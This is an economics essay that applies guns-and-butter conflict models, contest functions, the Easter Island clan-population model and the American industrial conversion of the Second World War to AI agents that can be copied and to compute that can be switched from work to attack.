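# Copyable Fighters and Convertible Compute: How AI Agents Change the Economics of Producing and Fighting

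## The standard model: one fixed endowment for producing and fighting

Economists who study conflict examine how people, firms and states divide their resources between making goods and fighting over them. In their basic model, each party starts with a fixed endowment, a stock of labour, land or anything else that has more than one use. The party uses part of that stock for production and the rest for appropriation, which means taking others' goods or defending its own. They call the goods "butter" and the means of fighting "guns".

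AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) fit this model poorly for two reasons. First, a party can copy its fighters. An army has to find and train each new soldier, but whoever holds an AI agent's files can start one more copy, or a thousand, on suitable machines. Second, a party can switch its compute (chips, and the electricity and time to run them) from work to attack unusually easily. A server that processes invoices in the morning can attack a network in the afternoon.

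### From Haavelmo to Hirshleifer

Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people put their efforts into either producing goods or appropriating what others have produced. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, quote the line and complain that mainstream economics never incorporated appropriation. Trygve Haavelmo was probably the first economist to model the choice, in 1954. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, Haavelmo thought appropriation mattered for understanding economic development, but his colleagues did not take up the idea, and it had none of the influence of his work in econometrics.

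Interest in the subject revived at the end of the 1980s. The economist Jack Hirshleifer published an early version of the standard model in 1988. Michelle Garfinkel followed in 1990 with a paper on arming as a strategic investment, Herschel Grossman in 1991 with a model of insurrections, and Stergios Skaperdas in 1992 with a model of cooperation and conflict where nobody enforces property rights. The parties in this literature have no court or police to enforce their contracts, so they can rely on a contract only as far as they can enforce it themselves.

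A brief search found no published model of production and appropriation in which the fighters are AI agents that their owners can copy. The closest match was *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025). One of its models splits a fixed stock of resources between humans and AI agents, gives each group its own production function and adds the two outputs. Neither group in that model can take from the other. The calculations below about copying and scale are therefore illustrations based on the standard formulas, not published results.

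### How the model works

In the standard model, two parties each have an endowment of R. (The model extends to more parties, which matters for the researcher Carl Shulman's groups of loyal copies, but two are enough here.) Each party turns G units of its endowment into guns, one for one, and the remaining R − G units into butter. Both parties' butter goes into a single pot, and they contest all of it.

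A contest success function turns the guns on each side into chances of winning. The usual choice is the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the competition for privileges such as licences and subsidies:

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

The exponent m, the decisiveness of the conflict, sets how much a lead in guns raises a party's chance of winning. A party with twice its rival's guns wins 59 per cent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 per cent if m is 1 and 89 per cent if m is 3. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, treat the exponent as a measure of how little luck affects the outcome. As m falls towards zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference, and as m grows without limit, the side with more guns always wins.

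A party's payoff is its chance of winning times the total butter:

V₁ = p₁ × B, where B = (R − G₁) + (R − G₂)

The model applies even without open conflict. If the parties are indifferent to risk, the same formula describes a settlement in which each takes a share of the butter equal to its chance of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that arms often serve as a deterrent or a bargaining tool. "Fighting" here includes guards and locks as well as battles, and for computers it includes security work.

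Each party now chooses its guns, taking the other's choice as given. One more gun does two things for party 1. It raises the chance of winning by m p₁p₂/G₁, and it removes one unit of butter from the pot. The lost unit costs party 1 only p₁, because party 1 would have enjoyed it only after a win. Party 1 stops adding guns where gain and cost are equal:

(m p₁p₂ / G₁) × B = p₁, which simplifies to G₁ = m p₂ B

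If the two parties are alike, each wins half the time and B equals 2(R − G). The condition becomes G = m(R − G), and so

G = mR / (m + 1)

With m = 1 and R = 100, each party buys 50 guns and makes 50 units of butter. The pot holds 100 and each party expects 50 from it, half of what each would have if neither armed. They cannot stop at fewer guns without an enforced agreement. If each held 40 guns, the pot would hold 120 and each would expect 60, but a party that went up to 41 would expect 60.2. Each party has the same incentive to add a gun at every level below 50. At 50, moving to 49 or 51 slightly lowers a party's expected payoff.

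The share of resources that goes to guns depends only on decisiveness, m. It is a third at m = 0.5, a half at m = 1 and three quarters at m = 3.

### What copying does to the endowment

Copying a software agent means duplicating some files, which takes storage and a connection. Each running copy also needs its own chips, power and time, so a party with one server can field only as many fighters as that server can run, even if it has a million copies stored.

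In the model, the endowment R is compute, and copying an agent does not by itself add to it. In Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, a new agent increases the total to be divided in a production-and-conflict model, while in a rent-seeking model one more claimant competes for a fixed total. A human newcomer can increase the total because he brings his own labor, but a software copy brings nothing until somebody buys, rents or steals a machine for it.

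Once one agent can do a job well, its owner can copy that skill to every machine at once, without waiting for each copy to learn it. One more skilled worker or fighter then costs only the hardware time. The owner can grow further by adding hardware, which raises R directly, or by running a better agent on the same hardware, which gets more out of each unit. If that agent is equally better at work and at attack, the effect on the party is the same as that of a larger R.

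The standard model fits convertible compute well in one respect. It assumes that a party can exchange butter for guns at one for one, with no loss or delay, which is a crude assumption for farmers and steelworks but a much better one for servers. Its timing fits less well, because each party chooses its guns once, without seeing the other's choice, while a party that can convert its compute in minutes can see what its rival does before choosing.

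### Growth on both sides

If both parties grow tenfold, to R = 1,000, and m stays at 1, the formula gives 500 guns each. Guns and butter both grow tenfold, but each party still wins half the time and still puts half its resources into fighting.

The reason is the ratio form. As Jia and colleagues note, if both sides multiply their efforts by the same number, their chances of winning don't change. (Theorists still build on this property; *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) states it as a requirement that the function meets.) Butter scales in the same way, so a party with 1,000 units faces the same choice it faced with 100, in larger units. In the baseline, copying that is open to both sides therefore makes both richer and better armed but doesn't change the share of resources they put into fighting.

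The result also holds with diminishing returns in production. If butter grows only with the square root of the resources behind it, the fighting share at m = 1 rises from a half to two thirds, but it is two thirds at every scale. The result holds too when one side has a built-in military advantage. Skaperdas and Vaidya represent this advantage with a weight, ψ, on one side's guns, which can stand for better technology or favourable ground. Adding up the two parties' conditions shows that total guns still equal m times total butter, so long as both parties make some butter. With ψ at 0.8, m at 1 and endowments of 100 each, the favoured party makes 33 guns and wins two times in three, while the other makes 67, so half of all resources still go into guns.

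A difference in what the two sides could earn by working does change who fights. Suppose party 1 makes four units of butter from each unit of its endowment and party 2 makes one. Party 1 then gives up four times as much butter for each gun. By the formulas of Garfinkel and Skaperdas, with m = 1 and endowments of 100, party 1 makes about 42 guns and party 2 about 83, so the less productive party wins two thirds of the time. Similarly, the more an owner's chips earn in honest work, the more the owner loses by turning them to attack, so owners of idle or badly paid chips have the least to lose.

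### Growth on one side

Suppose instead that only party 1 can multiply its resources. Its resources rise to 1,000, party 2's stay at 100, and m is 1. Party 1 now holds 91 per cent of all resources, but in the model it wins only about 70 per cent of the time.

Under the earlier rule, each party would buy 275 guns, but party 2 has only 100 units. It puts them all into guns and makes no butter. Party 1's best reply to 100 guns satisfies G² + 200G = 100,000, so G is about 232. With 232 guns against 100, party 1 wins about 70 per cent of the time.

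The larger party stops at 232 guns because one more would add about 0.7 units of expected butter through better odds and take away about 0.7 units through lost output. If it bought 900 guns, it would win nine times in ten, but the pot would be 100 units of butter instead of 768. The smaller party wins only three times in ten, so producing another unit of butter would add only 0.3 units to its expected butter, while another gun would add 1.6. It therefore puts its whole endowment into guns and expects about 232 units of butter, more than twice that endowment.

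Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. His explanation in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) is that poorer contenders have reason to fight harder and put relatively more into conflict, so they often gain ground on richer ones. In the table, one party's endowment grows while the other's stays at 100 and m stays at 1.

| Larger side's endowment | Its guns | Smaller side's guns | Larger side wins | Share of all resources in guns |
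|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 232 | 100 | 70% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 905 | 100 | 90% | 10% |

A party with up to three times the other's endowment gets no better odds, because the smaller party can still match its arms. Beyond that point, the odds improve slowly. The last column shows that the share of the whole economy going into fighting drops when one side is far ahead, because the smaller side has nothing left to arm with and the larger side has little need to. On these assumptions, if one side could add much more compute than the other, the economy would be more peaceful, but power would be very unequally distributed.

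It is less clear how much of this holds outside the example. Hirshleifer himself noted that when decisiveness is high enough, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one. With endowments of 1,000 and 100, the larger party wins about 85 per cent of the time at m = 2, 91 per cent at m = 3 and 94 per cent at m = 4, so here the paradox ends just above m = 3. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the result may fail when the two parties' inputs depend on each other in production. In *Continuing Conflict*, a model of two groups that contest a renewable resource over many periods, the paradox corrects itself, so a one-period result may not predict the course of a long rivalry.

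This result depends mainly on the assumption that all of both parties' output can be won by fighting. If only a tenth of it could be, then at the same numbers of guns, another gun would be worth 0.16 units to the small party and another unit of butter 0.93, so the small party would do better to make butter.

### Where neutrality fails

Hirshleifer was not content with the ratio form. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, set another beside it, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' guns. Economists call it the difference or logit form:

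p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(G₂ − G₁)))

Here k plays the same role as m in the ratio form. With k = 0.05, a side with 110 guns against 100 wins about 62 per cent of the time. If both sides have ten times as many guns, the side with 1,100 against 1,000 wins about 99 per cent of the time. The ratio form with m = 1 gives 52 per cent in both cases.

The ratio and difference forms make different assumptions about luck. Jia and colleagues show that both can be derived by assuming that the side with the better performance on the day wins. Given the right distribution of luck, the ratio form follows if performance is effort multiplied by a random factor, and the difference form follows if it is effort plus a random amount. When luck multiplies effort, it grows with the armies, so ten times the guns bring ten times the uncertainty. Added luck stays the same size, so a lead of 100 guns outweighs it where a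 lead of 10 did not.

With the difference form inside the guns-and-butter model, neutrality disappears. Working through the same steps as before, two equal parties each choose

G = R − 1/k

as long as R is larger than 1/k. With k = 0.05, each party keeps 20 units for butter however rich it is. At R = 100 it buys 80 guns. At R = 1,000 it buys 980, and the fighting share has gone from 80 to 98 per cent. Parties with endowments of 20 or less do not arm at all. Growth that is open to both sides can thus carry a pair from peace to something near total mobilisation, and it leaves neither with more butter than it had at the start of the arms race.

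The outcome also changes when only one party grows. With 1,000 units against 100, the larger party needs only about 174 guns to win about 98 per cent of the time. The smaller party still puts all its units into guns, but this is no longer enough to protect it.

Hirshleifer used a simpler model, a contest over a fixed prize, and there too scale determines whether peace can hold. With k = 0.04 and a prize of 100, neither side gains by arming first, so both stay unarmed and take 50 each. Peace holds only if the prize is no larger than 4/k, which is 100 here, so a prize of 1,000 would break it. Hirshleifer also found that one side may submit. If the prize is worth 400 to one party and 100 to the other, the first commits about 66 units to fighting, the second commits none, and they get 93 and 7 per cent of the prize.

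Neither outcome can last under the ratio form, which was Hirshleifer's main objection to it. If nobody has any guns, a party that buys even the smallest weapon goes from half the prize to all of it, so someone will always arm. One-sided submission is also unstable, because a party facing an unarmed rival can always cut its own guns a little further without losing anything. Since countries do sometimes live in peace and sometimes surrender, he argued that the ratio form cannot describe every conflict. He thought it suited clashes under nearly ideal conditions, on an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective, while the difference form suited conflicts with sanctuaries and refuges, poor information and a victor who gets exhausted or distracted.

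In contests over a fixed prize between well-matched rivals, the difference form often leaves no stable pair of choices, so each side does best to randomise. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give this as the reason economists use the form less. But being harder to work with doesn't make it a less accurate description of conflict, and in 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimate of any of these functions for conflict.

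Hirshleifer's criteria favour the difference form for an attack on a computer network. Networks have plenty of sanctuaries, such as offline backups and machines that the intruder never finds, and an intruder's information is usually poor. The difference form also gives the more pessimistic answer on scale. But Hirshleifer drew his criteria from military combat, and they may not carry over to networks.

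### When anarchy lasts

Two armed parties with no authority above them may go on for a long time, each dividing its resources between producing and fighting, or the arrangement may break down. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked what sustains such an arrangement. He uses "anarchy" to mean an order in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above, rather than chaos. His examples include rival nations, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and elephant seals.

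Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough for extra fighting effort to bring strongly diminishing returns, and if every contender's income stays above a viability minimum, below which it cannot carry on. Otherwise anarchy may give way to a hierarchy, or to what he called amorphy, where nobody holds on to resources and everyone consumes them on the move, as fish do in the open sea.

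In the guns-and-butter model, whether the parties can survive depends partly on how decisive fighting is. Two equal parties, each with endowment R, each expect R/(m + 1), where m is decisiveness. With an endowment of 100, each expects 50 at m = 1 and 25 at m = 3. If each needs 40 to survive, this rise in decisiveness alone leaves both with too little.

Copying may raise or lower decisiveness. Luck averages out across a large force of independent fighters, which should help the larger side. But copies of one agent are not independent, because they share the same blind spots. A trick that defeats one may defeat them all, so a large advantage in numbers can vanish at once. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

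The stability of anarchy also depends on how each party is organised. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) puts the breaking point in Hirshleifer's model, where each party acts as a single unit, at a decisiveness somewhat above one. He then lets each party be a group whose members would each rather leave the fighting to the others. He finds that this shirking keeps the mix of fighting and production stable even at high decisiveness and under strict income requirements, although the mix becomes easier to disturb. If copies of an agent all pursue their owner's aim without shirking, a party made of copies is closer to Hirshleifer's single unit than to Hausken's group, and anarchy would break down sooner.

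The effect on incomes is just as uncertain. In the economy of copied minds that the economist Robin Hanson describes, competition among cheap copies pushes wages down to about the cost of the hardware. A party that lives on its agents' earnings would then have little income above the viability minimum, and a small loss in a fight could end it. But the minimum may be much lower for software than for people, who must be fed even in a bad year. The owner of a thousand agents can switch off 990, keep the files, and restart them when there is money for electricity.

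## Easter Island: clans that raised more children to win disputes

In the standard model, each party decides how to use an endowment it already has. Parties can also decide how large to become. In *Easter Island's Collapse* (2007), the economists David de la Croix and Davide Dottori modelled two clans that live on a small island and raise children partly to have more fighters in the next generation.

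Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, lies in the Pacific about 3,700 km west of South America. In the history that de la Croix and Dottori set out to explain, fewer than 100 settlers arrived around 400 CE, and the population passed 10,000 sometime between 1400 and 1600. By then the islanders had cut down nearly all the trees. The population crashed in the 1600s, and Europeans found about 3,000 people there in 1722. Earlier economists had mostly explained the crash by assuming that people did not look ahead and multiplied whenever food was plentiful. De la Croix and Dottori asked whether a crash could also have happened if people did look ahead. Later research suggests that the crash never happened, so their paper is more useful as theory than as history.

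### How the race works

Each period in the model lasts 20 years, or one generation. At the start, each clan chooses how many children to have per adult, taking the other clan's choice as given. Once the children have grown up, the clans bargain over how to share the crop, because nobody on the island enforces property rights. If the talks fail, they fight. The winner takes the whole crop, less a fraction ω that the war destroys. Clan 1's chance of winning, p₁, follows the ratio form, with each clan's number of adults, N, in place of its guns.

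War never breaks out in the model, because both clans can foresee how it would go and settle on that basis. Clan 1's share of the crop is

θ₁ = γω + (1 − ω)p₁

Here γ stands for any other bargaining advantage, such as better land, and equals one half when there is none. A clan's share equals its chance of winning if war would destroy nothing, but if war would destroy half the crop, only half of the division depends on the clans' sizes. The more war would destroy, the less a clan's share of the food depends on its size.

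Adults in the model care about what they eat now and what their children will give them in old age. If the crop depends only on the island's natural resources, as with coconuts, extra workers do not increase the harvest. With each clan's share fixed, an extra child would then leave the parents with slightly less food. The only reason to raise more children in this case is that a larger clan takes a larger share from its neighbour.

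Each clan's best number of children rises with the other's. With m = 1, no loss from war and no burden from child-rearing, clan 1's best reply is

n₁ = √(n₂N₂/N₁)

where n is the number of children per adult. (The model has only one sex, so one child per adult keeps the population steady.) If the clans are equal in size and clan 2 plans 1.44 children per adult, clan 1 does best with 1.2. Each clan follows the other only part of the way, so this race stops at one child per adult. De la Croix and Dottori give an example with clans of 90 and 100 adults. The smaller one has 1.036 children per adult and the larger one 0.965, and the total stays at about 190.

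The race speeds up when numbers matter more. With m at 1.3, and with war destroying a tenth of the crop, the same two clans have 1.465 and 1.356 children per adult, and the population grows by 41 per cent in one generation. For two equal clans, the condition for the best reply simplifies as follows (the algebra is not in their paper):

n = q / (2 − q), where q = m(1 − ω)

The population is steady when q is 1, grows when q is above 1, and shrinks when q is below 1. Neither clan gains from the growth, because two equal clans split the crop evenly whatever their size.

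Population growth does its damage by depleting the resource. In the paper's example, the resource can regrow by at most 8 per cent per generation and each person removes 0.012 per cent of it, so no stock can last once the population exceeds about 667. If the two clans start with 190 people and keep growing at roughly the pace above, they pass 667 in the fourth generation. After that, the resource shrinks in every generation, and the crop shrinks with it. The clans foresee the next generation correctly, but they don't weigh what happens after their own lifetimes. Neither clan can save the resource alone, because a clan that had fewer children would lose food to the other.

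When raising children is also a burden on the parents, a poor harvest discourages births and the population can level off in time. De la Croix and Dottori's simulations give three outcomes. If fighting is decisive and war does the clans little harm, they exhaust the resource. If war does them great harm and numbers count for little, they have too few children and die out. Between these extremes, the population and the resource both last. A lighter burden of child-rearing or a more productive island makes exhaustion more likely, because either one makes children easier to raise.

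### Why Tikopia escaped

Tikopia, an island of 5 square kilometres in the Solomon Islands, kept a population of about 1,200 for centuries. Its people limited their numbers through celibacy, contraception, abortion and infanticide, and some young men went on sea voyages. The chiefs preached against population growth at a yearly ritual. Around 1600 the islanders got rid of their pigs because feeding them took too much food.

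De la Croix and Dottori think the clans on Tikopia had less to gain from a population race. War probably did them more harm, because about 20 cyclones a decade forced them to stockpile food and their fields needed almost constant work. Outnumbering an enemy may also have helped less, because Tikopia has stretches of makatea, a razor-sharp rock that would slow attackers, while a person could walk almost anywhere on Easter Island in a straight line. De la Croix and Dottori follow Hirshleifer in treating a defender's advantage as low decisiveness, meaning that greater numbers do less to determine who wins. Tikopia is also warmer and wetter than Easter Island, so its vegetation grows back faster.

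This explanation is plausible but loosely supported. De la Croix and Dottori inferred the cost and decisiveness of war from the landscape, already knowing which island was supposed to have collapsed, and they had only two islands to compare. Some of the geography counts against their explanation, since Tikopia is much smaller and started with proportionally less forest. The chiefs' yearly ritual suggests a simpler one, that the Tikopians had agreed to limit births and held each other to it. The model excludes such an agreement because each clan chooses its births separately.

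### What happens when fighters get cheaper

A child takes years of food and care to raise, while a further copy of a software agent costs only its hardware time. A simple calculation, which comes from no source but uses the standard formula, shows what the price of a fighter does by itself. Two sides contest a fixed prize V, and each fighter costs w. With the ratio form, side 1 stops adding fighters when the gain from one more equals its price:

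m p₁p₂V / N₁ = w

If the sides are alike, each wins half the time, and each side's total spending is

wN = mV/4

The price does not appear on the right-hand side. With V = 400 and m = 1, each side spends 100, which buys 10 fighters at a price of 10 and 1,000 fighters at a price of 0.1. In both cases each side expects 200 from the prize and keeps 100 after paying its fighters. Cheaper fighters mean more fighters but the same spending. (The formula holds up to m = 2, where each side spends everything it expects to win.)

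If only one side gets cheaper fighters, both sides spend less. Suppose side 1 pays 1 per fighter and side 2 still pays 10. Each then spends about 33, which buys about 33 fighters for side 1 and 3 for side 2, so side 1 wins 91 per cent of the time.

The result is less reassuring under the difference form. If neither side has any fighters, the first one is worth about kV/4 to the side that adds it, where k is how decisive a lead is. With k = 0.04 and V = 400, that is 4. At a price of 10 nobody arms, but at a price of 0.1 either side gains by arming first. This fall in price turns peace into an arms race, with spending on fighters rising from zero.

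Even under the ratio form, damage can grow while spending stays constant if fighters use up something that nobody pays for. Suppose both sides' fighters live off a common pasture that can feed 500. Twenty fighters would do it no harm, but 2,000 would ruin it. On the island, a clan that raised another child got the full benefit of its larger share, while both clans bore the damage to the resource. Software fighters mostly use chips and electricity, which have owners and prices. If the fighters make chips scarce, w rises and each side fields fewer fighters for the same money. The island's problem would return only where copies use something that has no price, or where their owners don't pay the full cost of what they use.

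Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert (2009), in *The economics of early social stratification*, reach a similar result in a model where population adjusts to the food supply. Two states are always at war, and in each, hereditary warriors own the land and peasants work it. When warriors cost more to raise and equip, there are fewer of them per peasant and each is richer. The warriors take a fixed fraction of the harvest, and between evenly matched states their plunder cancels out. Cheaper warriors would therefore mean a larger warrior class living on the same share of the food. Rowthorn and colleagues report that the historical evidence fits their prediction about costs and numbers.

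### Did the population collapse?

The history behind the Easter Island model has not held up well. Researchers can estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, used 201 dates from 47 places on the island where people had lived or produced food. They compared four models of population growth towards a ceiling. In one the ceiling was constant, and in the others it could change with palm cover, climate or both. For each model they drew 250,000 combinations of growth rates and other settings, simulated the dates each combination would leave behind, and kept the 1,000 combinations whose simulated dates best matched the real ones.

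All four fitted models show steady growth from settlement until Europeans arrived in 1722. DiNapoli and colleagues conclude that their results falsify claims of an earlier decline. That is a strong claim, since they acknowledge that their sample is too small to tell the four models apart, but none of the models supports a collapse.

DiNapoli and colleagues were partly replying to *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (Lima and colleagues, 2020), which used 244 radiocarbon dates from 95 sites and found population declines in 1430–1550 and 1640–1700. They object that about 70 of those dates came from ceremonial sites, which are weak evidence of population size, and that the data counted one settlement as about 15 separate sites. They also think the first decline is an artefact of converting radiocarbon ages into calendar years, because the conversion curve is steep in that period and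 can produce a false peak followed by a false fall.

Later genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the DNA of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. These islanders had probably lived after the supposed collapse but before the 1860s, when slave raids and smallpox cut the population to about 110. When a population has been small, certain genetic variants occur together in its descendants more often than chance would predict. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues used this pattern to estimate how the breeding population had changed over 100 generations. It was smallest about 800 years before these islanders were born, roughly when settlers arrived, and then grew steadily.

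They also simulated populations that suffered a second crash in later centuries. Histories in which half or fewer of the people survived fitted the DNA poorly, and those with no second crash fitted best. The collapse story requires that only 10 to 20 per cent survived. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues warn that their method tracks the direction of change rather than the number of people, and a mild decline would be harder to exclude. But genes and radiocarbon dates have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence against a collapse.

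The high peak population is also in doubt. Some estimates of up to 17,000 people were based on the area of the islanders' rock gardens, where stones protect the soil. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* found that earlier studies had overestimated this area. If the population never exceeded a few thousand, it could have been 3,000 in 1722 without an earlier crash.

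Nobody disputes that the forest disappeared, although rats that came with the settlers probably did some of the damage. It is uncertain whether the food supply shrank as well. DiNapoli and colleagues find no evidence that palms were an important food, and they argue that clearing them made room for gardens. This is a second problem for the model, in which clans ruin themselves by depleting a resource that the crop depends on.

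The anthropologist Carl Lipo, who worked on the radiocarbon study, objects more generally in Binghamton University's *Resilience, not collapse* that people on an isolated island see the consequences of overuse immediately and tend to manage their resources conservatively. But if each clan would lose food by holding back alone, the clans would also need an agreement like the one Tikopia seems to have had.

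The mechanism still holds in theory, whatever happened on Easter Island. It applies wherever a group's share depends on its relative size and each group sets its own size. De la Croix and Dottori mention Quebec, whose population more than doubled in 40 years in the mid-1800s in what people called the revenge of the cradles. The steady growth on Easter Island could have happened without any rivalry between clans, but it could also have come from a race that stopped short of disaster.

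### Twenty years or a few minutes

Other economists have included population in models of conflict without treating births as a way to win. *Plunder and tribute in a Malthusian world* (Chan and Laffargue, 2016) models an attacking and a defending country over many periods, with population following the food supply. In each period one country moves first and the other responds. The outcome depends on how efficient defence is and how far ahead the two rulers look. The paper compares this with a version in which the defender can offer tribute to buy peace. Paying for peace need not end a race for numbers, though. The island clans settle peacefully in every generation but still race to raise more children, because their numbers determine the terms of the settlement.

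In a model by Chu, Peretto and Furukawa (2024), a state's land determines the size of its population. This is closer to running software agents, where hardware determines the number of agents.

The biggest difference between clans and owners of AI agents is how quickly they can add fighters. A clan has to decide about 20 years ahead, while guessing how many children its rival will have. An owner with spare machines can wait until a dispute arises and then copy the agent. A rival will therefore care less about how many copies are running than about how many the owner could start. The two sides will then compete to build up chips and power supplies instead of fighters, and these still take a long time to build.

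Copies are also easier to get rid of. A clan that has raised too many children must feed them for life, even if the dispute ends. An owner of AI agents can switch off surplus copies and return the machines to productive work, so a short period of fighting need not leave a larger population behind.

But the speed of copying also makes restraint harder to police. On an island as small as Tikopia, neighbours could see a large family years before its sons were old enough to fight, so they had time to respond. A rival can't see stored copies, so it might get only a few minutes' warning that a party had broken an agreement to limit them. It would get more warning if the agreement limited hardware, because data centres are hard to hide and slow to build.

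## American industry in the Second World War: turning factories to arms

The longer it takes to turn productive capacity into arms, the more warning a rival gets. The best-documented large case is the American car industry of the 1940s. In 1938 it built 2.5 million cars, while the rest of the world built 1.5 million. In 1942 it built almost none, because its plants were making tanks, trucks, guns and aircraft engines.

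The whole economy changed almost as sharply. Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, puts American military spending from 1931 to 1938 at 1.0 to 1.5 per cent of GDP. The historian Christopher Tassava reports that defence spending rose from 1.6 per cent of GDP in 1940 to 16 per cent in 1942 and 37 per cent in 1945. He also reports that war-related production, a broader measure, rose from 2 per cent of national output to 40 per cent in 1943.

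### Six months or two years

The car industry's conversion to war work took about six months, counted from the order to stop making cars. In January 1942, a few weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the new War Production Board told car makers to stop building cars once they had filled that month's quotas. By July, according to Wanek, about 95 per cent of the industry was on war work. *The Auto Industry Goes to War* notes that no civilian cars left the factories until October 1945.

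But the government had begun preparing long before that. In the summer of 1940 President Roosevelt asked a commission to equip an army of two million, and that year 8 per cent of the car industry's workers worked on defence production. In April 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who ran the government's production office, persuaded the car makers to cut output by a fifth from August. They agreed partly because he measured the cut against a year of record output, so it would hardly affect their sales. He later announced a compulsory cut of 43 per cent. Counting from 1940, the conversion took two years.

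Converted plants also took time to produce weapons. Tassava notes that the car makers contributed little to aircraft production until 1943. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, puts the peak of American output in late 1943 and early 1944, about two years after Pearl Harbor.

### What slowed the car makers down

The biggest obstacle was that factories had the wrong tools for making arms. *Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) compares an Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac car engine. The Allison's connecting rod took 93 operations to make and its crankshaft 80, compared with 25 and 62 for the Cadillac's. The Allison's cylinder block had 17 pieces, while the Cadillac's was a single piece.

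Skills were a problem too. In 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed that the car makers use their spare capacity to build 500 aircraft a day. *Debate; Reuther Plan*, an article in his papers, dismisses the number as ridiculous because Detroit lacked some of the machine tools and skills needed to build aircraft. When Ford started making aircraft engines in a new plant in 1941, the first test runs showed that car workers struggled with the finer tolerances.

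Some products were much easier to switch to than others. Trucks and jeeps came mostly from converted plants, munitions needed new ones, and tanks and aircraft needed both. A maker of orange squeezers switched to gauges, and a fishnet mill to camouflage nets. In 1942 the government pamphlet *Conversion* estimated that machines and workers that had made $20 billion of goods in 1941 could switch to war production. The target for 1942 was $40 billion, so even on this hopeful estimate about half had to come from purpose-built plants.

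The owners were also reluctant. Car sales had nearly doubled between 1938 and 1941, and the opportunity cost of making guns was the money the plants would have earned from cars. A firm that converted early also risked losing customers to one that did not, and the new tools and training for making arms would be little use after the war.

The cost of retooling is harder to estimate, but some of it shows up as lower productivity. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, found that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output for a given amount of labour and capital) fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, or about 11 per cent in total. According to the summary in *Economics of the Second World War*, he attributes the fall mainly to manufacturers moving into product lines where they had little or no experience. The figure therefore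 reflects much more than new tools and is not an estimate of the cost of retooling.

Productivity didn't recover quickly when factories converted back to civilian production. In 1948 it was still about 9 per cent below its 1941 level. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, argues that what manufacturers had learned from mass-producing ships and aircraft was of little use in peacetime, because they never made that mix of goods again.

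A foreign government could have followed most of the conversion in the newspapers. The War Department surveyed 25,000 plants, Congress voted the money, and Roosevelt announced targets of 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks. In February 1942 the War Production Board invited the editors of trade papers to Washington and asked them to publicise the conversion.

### Why a fast conversion can start a war

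Convertible compute avoids most of these delays. Some chips can do only one job, but the owner of general-purpose chips can switch them from production to fighting by running a different program, without new tools or retraining. A data centre probably looks much the same from outside either way. The owner also gives up little by switching, because it is easy to switch back.

Those delays, however, protected rivals. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why. War destroys things, so there is always some division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to agree on it is that power is about to shift. The side growing stronger would have to promise to be generous later, when it will have a strong incentive to break the promise. The side growing weaker can foresee this and may attack while its chances are still good.

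An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. Two parties share an output of 1 per period, and each values the next period's output at 0.9 of this period's. If they fight, war destroys a tenth of all output from then on and the winner takes the rest. The values below are averages per period.

A party that has a 50 per cent chance of winning today can expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from fighting. Suppose that its chance will fall to 20 per cent next period and stay there. Its rival will then be able to get 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves at most 0.28 for the weaker party. To keep the peace, the rival can hand over the whole of this period's output, but one period makes up only a tenth of the total value. Waiting is therefore worth at most

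0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.35

This is less than 0.45, so the party fights now. If its chance will fall only to 45 per cent, the rival can later insist on 0.495. Waiting is then worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.505 = 0.55, so the party waits.

In these figures, the weaker party keeps everything that peace saves. If the rival instead concedes only what the weaker party could get by fighting, waiting is worth 0.26 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. The weaker party makes the same choices either way.

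The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the fall from 50 to 20 per cent comes in three equal steps, one per period, the rival can hand over three periods' output before the shift is complete. This makes waiting worth up to 0.48, so the party does not fight. If the whole shift happens in one period, any fall of more than about 18 points leads to war. If it takes only minutes, the rival can hand over almost nothing in the meantime, and a fall of about 11 points is enough to cause war.

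Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, draws on the political scientist Jack Levy for two more reasons why rapid shifts in power are dangerous. Leaders of a weakening state take a rapid shift as a sign of how far ahead the rival will end up, and they have less time to find allies or reach a settlement. His examples of preventive attacks include Israel's strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

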